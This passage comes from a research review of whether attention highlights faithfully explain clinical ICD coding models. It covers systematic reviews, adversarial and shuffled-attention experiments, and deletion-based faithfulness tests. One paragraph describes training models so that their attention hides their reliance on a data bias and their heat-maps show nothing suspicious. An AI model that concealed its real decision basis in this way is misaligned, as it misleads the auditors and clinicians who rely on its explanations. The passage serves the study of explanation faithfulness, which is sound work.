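More recent work on coding has similar gaps. Tangudomkit and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of ICD-10 coding from 2020 to 2025 and found that many provided no code and most used data from a single site. They scored each study from 0 to 1 for reproducibility and transparency, averaged over code, the detail needed to rebuild the model, and ethics approval. Scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.87. Of the 24 systems, 21 had never left the research stage, three had reached a pilot, and none was in routine use. So there is no evidence from daily use of these systems, such as coders noticing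 over several months that the highlights are often wrong, to make up for the missing experiments.

### How many papers tested their explanations

Huang and colleagues found a dedicated evaluation of the explanations in only three of the 42 papers. HLAN's developers assessed its highlights themselves, while Teng and colleagues asked clinicians to assess theirs. The third paper, by Farruque and colleagues in 2021, was on detecting symptoms of depression in text and introduced a numerical index of explainability. Its method builds explanations from the grammatical structure of the sentence rather than from attention.

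Two of the 11 attention papers in the review evaluated their explanations, both for models that assign codes to MIMIC-III notes. Both evaluations were qualitative and relied on human judgement, which can support a claim that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful. As Huang and colleagues describe them, then, none of the 11 papers tested whether the highlighted words determined the prediction. Developers are also poor judges of whether their own highlights are plausible, because they have a stake in the answer and usually aren't trained in clinical coding.

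Huang and colleagues say evaluations are scarce partly because healthcare data rarely come with a ground truth for explanations. This is a fair excuse for not measuring plausibility, because someone has to pay coders or clinicians to mark the evidence in hundreds of notes. But faithfulness can be tested without these annotations, by deleting the highlighted words and recording the change in the prediction, so the excuse is weaker there.

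A second review of the same years used different sources and found a somewhat higher share. In *From admission to discharge*, Klug, Beckh and colleagues (2024) mapped research on medical language processing onto the stages of a hospital stay. They started with 8,527 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops on medical text, dated from the end of 2018 to December 2022. Filtering by title words left 609, and removing papers without medical relevance left about 480. Two reviewers labelled each paper, and a third settled doubtful cases.

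Only 21 papers (4%) explicitly mentioned explainability or interpretability. The 4% is a share of all the medical papers, including studies of social media posts, not just the 185 that dealt with clinical work in hospitals. The count seems too low to cover every paper that contains either word. Klug and colleagues had a label for explainability as a secondary task, so the 21 are probably the papers that treated it as a topic. The count may well leave out a paper that printed one attention heat-map in an appendix.

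Six of the 21 papers reported a quantitative or qualitative evaluation of their explanations. In three of those six, one or two clinicians did the evaluation. Most of the other papers claimed that their model was more interpretable without measuring it. Klug and colleagues describe this reliance on anecdotal evidence as "a fundamental flaw in the field". They also point out that papers often don't state what the explanation is for, which makes it hard to decide what would count as success.

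About 40% of the 21 papers used feature attribution, and a similar share had interpretable components or an interpretable design. Klug and colleagues give no separate figure for attention, so their count can't show whether researchers test attention more or less often than other methods. They acknowledge leaving out general machine learning conferences and medical venues. Clinicians are more likely to publish in medical venues, so the review may have missed some evaluations by users.

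The difference between three papers in 42 and six in 21 is hard to interpret because the numbers are so small. The samples may also overlap, since at least one of Huang and colleagues' 42 papers appeared at a workshop that Klug and colleagues searched. The share of papers that tested their explanations would plausibly be higher among those that treat explanation as a topic than among those that mention it as an advantage of a new model. Even in the sample with the higher share, most papers offered explanations without testing them.

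Tangudomkit and colleagues reviewed newer work, scoring each of 24 studies on ten criteria worth up to one point each. A study got the full point for explainability if it reported any explanation method, and zero if it didn't. A study that printed an attention heat-map without checking it therefore got the same point as one that tested its explanations thoroughly. Attention visualisation and rationale extraction were the most common methods. The reviewers note that researchers still debate whether attention weights reflect a model's decision process, but they didn't account for this in their scoring.

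In the table of scores, 11 studies have the point for reporting an explanation method and 13 do not, so 54% reported none. The text of the review gives 48.0% instead, with a denominator of 30 because some studies fell into more than one category. But 13 out of 30 is 43%, and 48% of 30 is 14.4, which can't be a number of studies. The table is more reliable because it lists every study by name. By either figure, about half of the studies reported no explanation method.

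The point for explainability has a large effect on the overall ratings. The reviewers rated seven studies "high quality", which requires a total of at least 8.0. All seven have the point, and without it each would drop to the category below. A study by Ponthongmak and colleagues missed the top category with 7.92 points because it reported no explanation method. With the point, it would have scored 8.92, the highest total in the review. A single untested heat-map could therefore change how a reader of the review ranks the evidence. The reviewers describe the total as an index of how complete the reporting is, and it is best read that way.

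The selection of studies also limits what this review can show about attention. Tangudomkit and colleagues excluded work on ICD-9, which rules out much of the research on MIMIC-III. They required every study to report how well its model predicted codes and to compare it with another approach, so a paper devoted only to testing explanations would not qualify. The two people who screened the papers agreed only modestly. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.37 for titles and abstracts and 0.54 for full texts. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair of reviewers might have chosen a noticeably different set of 24 studies.

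Other reviews from 2026 also criticise weak evaluation, though they are further from clinical text. Fotopoulos, in a scoping review of explainable AI for cancer imaging, calls the evidence on how researchers implement, validate and report explanations fragmented. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, describe an "evaluation crisis" in the wider field of medical AI. They found no randomised evaluation of a large pretrained model in diabetes care in the literature up to December 2025, though they chose their studies by judgement rather than by a systematic search. Their criticism concerns the models as a whole, which suggests that the shortage of tests is not limited to explanations.

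The table below lists the three reviews with usable counts. The shares cannot be compared directly, because Huang and colleagues counted papers that use an explanation method, while Klug and colleagues counted papers that discuss explainability. In both reviews, "evaluated" covers anything from a numerical index to one clinician's opinion.

| Review | Period covered | Papers | Papers that evaluated their explanations |
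|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2018 to 2022 | 42 with an explanation method | 3 (7%) |
| Klug and colleagues | End of 2018 to 2022 | 21 that mention explainability, out of about 480 | 6 (29%) |
| Tangudomkit and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | 24 on ICD-10 coding, 11 with an explanation method | Not recorded |

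## Tests that change the attention weights

One way to test whether attention is faithful is to change the attention weights in a trained model and see whether the prediction changes. If the highlighted words are the reason for a prediction, moving the weight onto other words should change it.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could often change the weights substantially with almost no effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this result proves less than it seems to. Wiegreffe also co-wrote the CAML paper, which Jain and Wallace list among the works that present attention as a way to interpret a model. Jain and Wallace admit that one of the two of them had made a similar claim himself.

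### Three medical tasks

Most of the data in this debate is film reviews, news articles and short questions, but three tasks are medical. Two use discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and the third uses tweets.

| Task | Question | Average length in tokens | Test texts (no / yes) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Does the summary have the ICD-9 code for diabetes? | 1,858 | 1,295 / 319 | 0.79 |
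| Anemia | Is the patient's anaemia chronic rather than acute? | 2,188 | 460 / 802 | 0.92 |
| Drug reactions | Does the tweet mention an adverse drug reaction? | 20 | 3,636 / 487 | 0.61 |

The F1 scores are for "yes" answers from Jain and Wallace's main model, a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer on top. Each task is a single yes/no question, so the model computes one set of weights per text. None of the experiments below used a coding model with label-wise attention, which computes thousands of sets per text.

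### Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranks the words in the same order as two other measures of importance. One is the gradient, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other is the leave-one-out score, the change in the output when they remove one word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

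| Task and class | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, word-by-word encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, no | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, yes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Drug reactions, no | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Drug reactions, yes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that attention and the gradient rank two randomly chosen words from a summary in the same order 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

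The last column is for a simpler model that computes each vector from one word alone, with no context. Attention agrees with the gradient much better in this model, but part of the improvement is automatic because, if the weights are fixed and each vector depends on one word, the gradient for a word contains that word's attention weight as a factor. The leave-one-out scores don't have this problem, and they also agreed better with attention in the simpler model, by about 0.375 on average across the datasets. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the LSTM causes the weaker agreement by mixing information from the whole text into every vector.

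A highlight shows perhaps ten words out of nearly 2,000, but tau counts a swap between the 1,200th and 1,201st words as much as a swap between the first two. Disagreement over the many irrelevant words could therefore hide good agreement at the top. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, and the same noise should have affected that comparison.

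In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson's correlation instead of tau, which gives large scores more influence. For an ordinary LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.65 on Diabetes, 0.63 on Anemia and 0.65 on the tweets. Pearson's correlation is usually higher than tau on the same data, so it isn't clear that these higher figures reflect better agreement. If the scores were normally distributed, which attention weights are not, a correlation of 0.65 would correspond to a tau of about 0.45.

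This doesn't prove that attention is wrong where it differs from the gradient, and Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradients as the ground truth. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing and instead criticized the experiments that came next.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

These experiments need one distance for outputs and another for attention weights. For outputs, Jain and Wallace use the total variation distance,

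$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i}|,$$

where $i$ runs over the possible answers. With two answers, this is just the change in the probability of "yes". If it falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the distance is 0.15.

For two sets of attention weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ over the same text, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, m),$$

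where $m$ is the average of the two sets and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln (p_j/q_j)$. It is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when they put their weight on entirely different positions.

In the shuffling experiment, Jain and Wallace computed the LSTM's vectors as usual, then randomly reassigned the attention weights among the positions. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had originally had a very large weight and a heat map would suggest that the prediction depended on it.

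For each text separately, the adversarial experiment uses an optimiser to find weights as far as possible from the original ones that change the output by no more than 0.01. The optimiser often found weights close to the maximum distance of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" while the adversarial ones highlight "was", and the model gives the same score with both.

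The main exception is a clinical task, predicting diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the optimiser couldn't find very different weights that preserved the prediction, though it could when the model predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace, who call this "the exception rather than the rule", think that a few words are such reliable signs of diabetes that the prediction collapses if the model gives them too little weight.

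The exception is the relevant case for a coder, though, because coding software shows highlights for the codes it proposes, which are positive predictions. A summary for a patient without diabetes usually has no particular words that make the answer "no", so it isn't surprising that the weights hardly matter in that case.

The adversarial distance compares attention weights by position, even when the same words appear at different positions. If a doctor has pasted the same sentence into a clinical note twice, moving all the weight from one copy to the other produces the maximum distance of 0.69, although a reader would see the same explanation. Repetition therefore tends to make attention look easier to manipulate than it is, yet attention on the positive Diabetes notes was still hard to manipulate.

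### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the model. The attention layer, encoder and output layer are trained together, but none of them produced the adversarial weights. An optimiser that can freely set 179 weights for an average film review, and has to match only one output, will nearly always succeed. It also starts again for each text, so nobody has shown that any single trained model would produce all of the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests and ran them on both MIMIC tasks, but not on the tweets, because some tweets were no longer available.

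| Model | Diabetes F1 | Anemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| LSTM trained with uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 |

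If a model predicts just as well with uniform attention weights, the learned weights contribute little, and there is no point in debating what they explain. Uniform weights made almost no difference to performance on two news datasets, and *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports the same for film reviews. Of the six datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter tested, Diabetes had the largest drop in performance (0.069) and Anemia the second largest, so these clinical tasks are among the fairer tests of attention as explanation.

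Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. On Diabetes, the weights for negative notes already varied a great deal, which makes the adversarial results for those notes less impressive. But this variation is also a problem for using attention as an explanation, because a hospital that retrained its model could see different words highlighted in the same negative note for no medical reason.

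**Weights as a guide for a simpler model.** They then imposed the LSTM's weights on a model that processes each word separately. On Diabetes, this model scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.753 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are arbitrary.

It is less clear that the weights carry information about how the LSTM made its prediction. The LSTM computes them after processing the whole note, so they can reflect its answer. Suppose it attended to drug names in notes it classified as positive and to full stops in the rest. A simpler model given these weights could learn that a heavily weighted full stop means "no", and would score well even though full stops are not evidence for that answer.

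**An adversarially trained model.** The last test addresses the complaint about detached weights directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. Its training loss for each text is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $b$ is the original model, $a$ is the adversary and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes the weights apart.

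For both clinical tasks, a second model can be trained to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights. On Diabetes, this adversarial model matched the original F1 of 0.775, and its weights diverged from the original's by 0.409 on average. On Anemia, it reached an F1 of 0.942 with a divergence of 0.481. Second models trained only to imitate the predictions had divergences of 0.098 and 0.056, respectively.

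Wiegreffe and Pinter found limits to how far the weights could change without reducing accuracy. When they pushed the Diabetes weights to a divergence of 0.646, F1 fell to 0.690, below the score for uniform weights. For positive Diabetes notes, even small changes to the weights reduced accuracy. They conclude that attention can be manipulated, but much less than the note-by-note search suggests.

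They also used adversarial weights to guide the word-by-word model. These weights did badly on Diabetes (0.503) but as well as the original weights on Anemia (0.932). They attribute the Anemia result to the large share of positive notes and to a few highly predictive words. The Diabetes result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the adversary that supplied the weights had an F1 of 0.690 and already predicted less well than the original model. On film reviews, the same setting produced an adversary that predicted as well as the original, but its weights still guided the word-by-word model poorly.

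### "An" explanation and "the" explanation

Both sides found very different attention weights that give nearly the same predictions, but they disagree about what this implies. Much of the disagreement is about whether a prediction can have more than one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention offers one possible explanation, not the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

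This is clearly right for some notes. If a summary contains both "hypothyroidism" and "levothyroxine", and either word alone would lead the model to assign the code, then highlighting only one gives a correct but incomplete explanation. One word is enough for a coder who wants support for the code, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs to see both. If a phrase from a hospital template would also have led the model to assign the code, highlighting only "hypothyroidism" would keep the developer from seeing that shortcut.

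But the defence doesn't cover every case. In the film review, "was" is not a second good reason for a negative score. The output stayed the same because the LSTM had spread the negative signal over many positions, including the position of "was". An alternative highlight can therefore mean either that the text has two pieces of evidence or that the position of the weight is only weakly related to the evidence. Neither the shuffling nor the adversarial search can distinguish these cases.

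Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their argument depends on what people want from an explanation. If it only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative attention weights is irrelevant, and researchers should ask human judges. If it has to be faithful, they agree that alternatives are a reason for concern. Even then, their own adversary isn't clear evidence against attention, because it is a different network with a different encoder and could be using different words. It counts against attention only if two models that make the same predictions must reach them in the same way, which is one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified without endorsing.

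Developers can also manipulate attention weights on purpose. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) describes a study in which Pruthi and colleagues (2019) added a term to the training loss that steers attention away from chosen words. The models stayed accurate. A developer could in principle train a model that relies on a bias in the data while its heat-maps show nothing suspicious, so an auditor can't clear a model from its attention weights alone.

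### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a narrower question, whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that go into the attention layer. This test was easier to pass because it ignored how those vectors relate to the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their data were reviews and questions from a website, with five or ten classes and no clinical text.

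Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But the effect was often very small. In models that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer, 84% to 90% of cases kept the same predicted class after either removal.

Another test removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should change the class after few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than random order but more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

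This is to be expected because the total in the three-word note is $\sum_j a_j (z \cdot t_j)$, so its gradient with respect to the weight $a_j$ is $z \cdot t_j$, the factor an attention highlight leaves out. Serrano and Smith also tried the product of the gradient and the weight, which corresponds to a token's full contribution. This often needed slightly fewer removals still.

The share of tokens that had to be removed before the class changed depended heavily on the encoder. It was often large with a recurrent encoder over the whole text, far smaller with a convolution over five words, and smaller again with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. If this carries over to clinical notes, highlights from CAML, which has a ten-word window, should be more informative than highlights from LAAT, whose LSTM covers the whole note.

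### Why shuffling often changes so little

The same sum shows how a model can ignore a shuffle. Suppose every token's vector points towards the answer equally strongly, so that $z \cdot t_j = c$ for all of them. Then

$$\sum_j a_j (z \cdot t_j) = c \sum_j a_j = c,$$

whatever the weights are. An LSTM can get close to this by copying its conclusion into every position.

Tutek and Šnajder checked for this by computing the probability the model would give if all the attention were on a single token. In one film review, nearly every token, including words that express no opinion, gave almost the same probability as the whole text. The single-token probability, averaged over correctly classified texts, was 0.887 for one news dataset but 0.568 for Anemia, where 0.5 would be neutral. Most positions in an Anemia note therefore hold little information about the answer.

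This fits what happened when they changed the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 5 points out of 100 on the film-review sentences, but on Anemia it lowered F1 from 92.4 to 70.0, below the score of about 78 that a program would get by always answering "chronic". On Diabetes, every change they made to the weights reduced F1 to 0, which means the models no longer found any positive cases. Shuffling attention weights therefore does affect performance on both MIMIC tasks, contrary to the popular summary of this debate.

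Uniform weights did little harm in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, where the F1 on Diabetes was still 0.706. They fixed the weights before training, so the LSTM could learn to manage without attention. Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned weights after training, when the rest of the model had come to depend on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment therefore tests whether the task needs attention, while Tutek and Šnajder's tests whether a particular trained model does, which is closer to what a user of that model wants to know.

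But a model that depends heavily on its weights can still produce a misleading highlight. In the invented three-word note, shuffling the weights moves the probability of hypothyroidism between 0.58 and 0.89, so the output is quite sensitive to them. Yet the original weights highlight "takes", even though most of the contribution comes from "levothyroxine". Passing the shuffling test is necessary for attention to be a faithful explanation, but not sufficient.

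### Training models to have more faithful attention

If the token vectors are too similar, developers can train the model to keep them apart. Mohankumar and colleagues measured similarity by conicity, the mean cosine between each token's vector and the average of all the vectors in the text. Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The team added it to the training loss as a penalty and called the resulting model a diversity LSTM.

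| | Diabetes | Anemia | Drug reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conicity, ordinary LSTM | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Conicity, diversity LSTM | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | 92.3% | 88.5% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy, diversity LSTM | 92.0% | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| Correlation with gradients, ordinary LSTM | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with gradients, diversity LSTM | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy on the medical tasks, and attention agreed better with the gradients. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to find a small set of words from which the model could still predict accurately, and measured the share of attention those words received. With the diversity LSTM, the share rose from 0.74 to 0.83 on Diabetes, from 0.61 to 0.74 on Anemia and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the tweets. The Diabetes result is the easiest to interpret because the sets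 of words got shorter. On Anemia and the tweets they got longer, and a longer set automatically receives more attention.

Conicity can't be the whole explanation either. The Diabetes vectors are more alike than the Anemia vectors, yet in Tutek and Šnajder's experiments only the Diabetes model collapsed completely when they changed its attention weights. Vectors can be similar overall and still differ in the one direction that determines the prediction.

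Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each of the LSTM's vectors close to the word at its position. One method, which they call tying, penalises the squared distance between the vector and the word's original embedding. Another hides some words during training and makes the model predict them as an extra task. On Anemia, both methods made the model more dependent on its attention weights. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 27.6 points with tying and 37.7 with word prediction, compared with 22.4 for the ordinary model. Both methods also lowered F1 before shuffling, from 92.4 to 91.3 with tying and 89.7 with word prediction.

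These methods address the right problem, since a highlight on a word is easier to defend if the vector at that position mostly represents that word. But neither paper shows that its method makes highlights on clinical notes correct. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful attention partly by whether it falls on words a human would consider relevant, which mixes faithfulness with plausibility. They acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof and that one bad explanation could matter when people act on it.

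### A reassessment from information theory

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) came to a more favourable view in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They collected the most attended vector from every text in a dataset, then the second most attended, and so on. For each rank, they estimated the mutual information between the vectors and the model's outputs. If attention works as an explanation, the top-ranked vectors should be the most informative about the outputs.

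For an LSTM with additive attention, the kind used in most of the experiments above, the ranks agreed closely, with a weighted Kendall correlation that averaged 0.92 over all the datasets. Across three types of encoder, the correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention and only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, so the agreement depends a lot on the design of the attention layer.

They then tested whether the attention layer was responsible for the match. When they fixed the weights and retrained the rest of the model, the correlation, which had been close to 1 on both Diabetes and Anemia, fell by 1.23 and 0.97 respectively. When they fixed the vectors and retrained only the attention layer, the correlation stayed the same or improved slightly, so the attention layer had evidently learned to find the informative vectors.

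Wen and colleagues also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training. The correlation fell by only 0.05 on Diabetes and 0.02 on Anemia and the tweets, which they count as evidence that attention is robust. The small drop could equally reflect a weakness of the measure. On Diabetes, the two models had clearly different weights (a divergence of 0.464) and would highlight different words in the same notes, yet both sets of weights got nearly the same high score.

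Perhaps both sets are accurate, because each encoder has moved the information to the positions that its own attention layer weights most heavily. Attention would then be a good guide to the vectors but a poor one to the words, which are all a coder sees. Wen and colleagues name this gap as the main limitation of their work. Their correlation also covers a whole dataset, so it can be high even if the highlight on a particular note is wrong.

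### From recurrent networks to transformers

Nearly all of these results come from recurrent networks, usually with a single LSTM layer, and the argument about mixed vectors depends on that design. Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention and multi-head attention could behave differently. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2021) also used LSTMs in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*. For pairs of sentences, they compared the attention weights with the words that people had marked and found only a loose relation.

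It is hard to guess whether the weights would matter more or less in a transformer. Depth probably makes them matter less. In experiments on film reviews that Tutek and Šnajder describe as preliminary, the loss from shuffling the weights fell from 13.4 points with one LSTM layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, and the transformer in PLM-ICD has twelve layers. But BERT-type models learn by predicting hidden words, and training LSTMs on the same task made their attention matter more.

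The number of labels could matter as well. A coding model has to extract evidence for many different codes from one set of vectors, so it can't copy a single yes/no answer into every position as an LSTM for film reviews can. That should make its label-wise weights harder to replace. PLM-ICD predicted much worse when trained without its label-wise layer, which shows that the task benefits from attention but not how far a trained model depends on its weights. A researcher could measure that dependence by shuffling the weights for one code at a time in a trained PLM-ICD and recording the change in that code's probability.

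## Tests that remove the highlighted text

Changing the attention weights leaves the note intact, so the model's vectors can still carry information from any word in it. A more direct test is to delete the highlighted words, rerun the model and measure how far the prediction falls. Readers usually assume the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and deletion tests this assumption. Researchers can also use the test to compare attention with gradients or any other method that picks out words.

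### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues put forward the two usual versions of the test in 2019 with ERASER, a benchmark for language models that give rationales for their predictions. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives a code after reading the full note $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted words, and let $x \setminus r$ be the note without them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

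If the highlight contains everything the model relied on, deleting it should make the probability fall a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If the highlight is enough on its own, keeping only those words should barely change the probability, so a low sufficiency score is good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means the highlighted words are insufficient.

Comprehensiveness can be misleading for clinical notes because they often repeat information. Suppose a summary mentions hypertension twice, once in the history and once in the discharge diagnoses, and a model gives the code for hypertension a probability of 0.90. The display highlights only one mention. Deleting that mention lowers the probability to 0.88, deleting both lowers it to 0.15, and keeping only the highlighted one gives 0.85. The comprehensiveness of the single highlight is 0.02, which would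 normally suggest that the model hardly used the word. If the display had highlighted both mentions, the score would have been 0.75 for the same model and note.

The single highlight has a sufficiency score of 0.05, so the word supports the code almost on its own, and the low comprehensiveness score must be due to other evidence in the note. That is enough for a coder, but a developer looking for shortcuts in the model can take the comprehensiveness score of 0.02 as a fair warning that the highlight is incomplete.

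Real notes can be more repetitive than this. Li and colleagues print an annotated summary in which two annotators marked the same four mentions of hypertension. Deleting every copy of a highlighted word would help only a little, since doctors also write the same thing in other ways. *The Anatomy of Evidence* lists "HTN" and "hypertensive" among the phrases that coders marked for the hypertension code.

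### Averaging over many deletions

A single score also depends on how many words the display highlights, which is usually an arbitrary choice. To avoid this, researchers often delete the words one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and average the fall over all the steps. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

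$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, p(x) - p(x \setminus r_{1:i}) \,\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $r_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ tokens in the ranking. For comprehensiveness the deletions start from the top of the ranking, and a high average is good. For sufficiency they start from the bottom. A good ranking then leaves the important words until last, so the average fall is low.

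The average is higher when a ranking puts both mentions of hypertension near the top. Suppose the note has ten words and the other eight don't affect the probability. If the two mentions come first, the probability is 0.02 below its original value after the first step and 0.75 below it after each later step, so the average fall is 0.68. If one mention comes first and the other last, the average fall is 0.09.

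In a note of 2,000 words, though, the average is much less sensitive. It is 0.75 when both mentions are at the top of the ranking, and still 0.68 when the second mention is in 200th place, too low for any display to show. If the test stops after 100 deletions, the first ranking scores 0.74 and the second scores 0.02. The stopping point therefore matters for long notes, and published scores with different stopping points aren't comparable.

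### Deletion in three coding models

Li and colleagues ran both tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. They used MIMIC-III with ICD-9 codes and MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 codes, each dataset once with all codes and once with only the 50 most frequent. They deleted either the tokens with the largest attention weights or all the other tokens, then ran the trained model on the remaining text.

They measured the percentage fall in Precision@N over a whole dataset, not the fall in each code's probability. Precision@N is the share of the model's N highest-ranked codes that are correct. N was 8 with all codes and 5 with the frequent ones. For example, a 25% fall would reduce a precision of 0.80 to 0.60.

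PLM-ICD performed well when given only the tokens with the highest attention weights. With 200 of these tokens, or 11% to 16% of the text, its precision fell by about 10% for the frequent codes and 25% for all codes. LAAT performed about as well, and CAML performed worse than both in three of the four settings. Deleting these tokens instead reduced LAAT's performance most, especially in the same three settings. PLM-ICD's performance fell less than LAAT's, and on the two ICD-9 datasets it also fell less than CAML's.

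So the most attended tokens carry much of the information these models need. But 200 tokens, or nearly 150 words in PLM-ICD, is far more than a coder would see highlighted, and could include whole lines of a medication list. We can't tell from this result whether the top five words would be enough.

Precision@N can also hide the effect on individual codes. If the probability of hypertension falls from 0.95 to 0.60 and the code is still among the top eight, the precision doesn't change. Even if the code drops out, another correct one may take its place, because a record usually has many codes. Precision@N shows how useful the model's list of suggestions would still be after the text is removed, but testing whether a particular highlight was the reason for a particular code requires measuring the change in that code's probability.

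Li and colleagues suggest that deletion hurt PLM-ICD's performance less because pretraining made the model more robust, so that it can extract enough information from the words that remain. Repetition in the notes could well be part of the explanation, but it can't explain the difference alone, since all three models were given the same notes. A pretrained model may recognise "HTN" or a blood-pressure drug as evidence after "hypertension" has been deleted, whereas LAAT may have learned to depend on that one word.

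Another possibility is that PLM-ICD's attention weights are less faithful. If a word such as "and" gets a large weight because its vector carries content from nearby words, deleting "and" leaves those words in the note. The sufficiency results count against this as the whole explanation, because a model whose most attended tokens were mostly irrelevant should have done badly with only those tokens. But they don't rule it out, because 200 tokens are enough to include both the irrelevant words and the real evidence.

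Part of the difference may be due to token size. CAML and LAAT use whole words as tokens, while PLM-ICD uses pieces of words, so deleting 200 tokens removes about a quarter less text from PLM-ICD's input. Li and colleagues also used a single random seed for all their training, and attention weights can vary a lot from one training run to the next.

A fairer comparison would delete the same words for all three models. Li and colleagues' dataset, RD-IV-10, would suit this because their annotators marked every passage they could find that supported each code. If PLM-ICD still predicted hypertension without any of the marked passages, its robustness would better explain the earlier result. If it failed like the others, the tokens with the largest weights probably did not include all the evidence.

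### Attention compared with other methods

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of ranking the words for the same model. They wrote that no earlier study of medical coding had tested whether explanations were faithful or compared attention with the established alternatives.

Their model is PLM-ICD with a slightly different attention layer, because the original sometimes crashed in training. They trained it ten times from different random starting points and tested the explanations on 61 MIMIC-III summaries with about 14 codes each. Their scores measure the fall in a code's probability as a share of the original probability, averaged over the top 100 tokens. For comprehensiveness they masked up to 100 of the highest-ranked tokens, and for sufficiency they masked everything except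 those tokens. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, comprehensiveness came close to 1 and sufficiency close to 0, and the methods were hard to tell apart.

| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Standard deviations of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 and 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.08 and 0.07 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.02 and 0.08 |
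| Attention × its gradient | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.07 and 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.01 and 0.03 |
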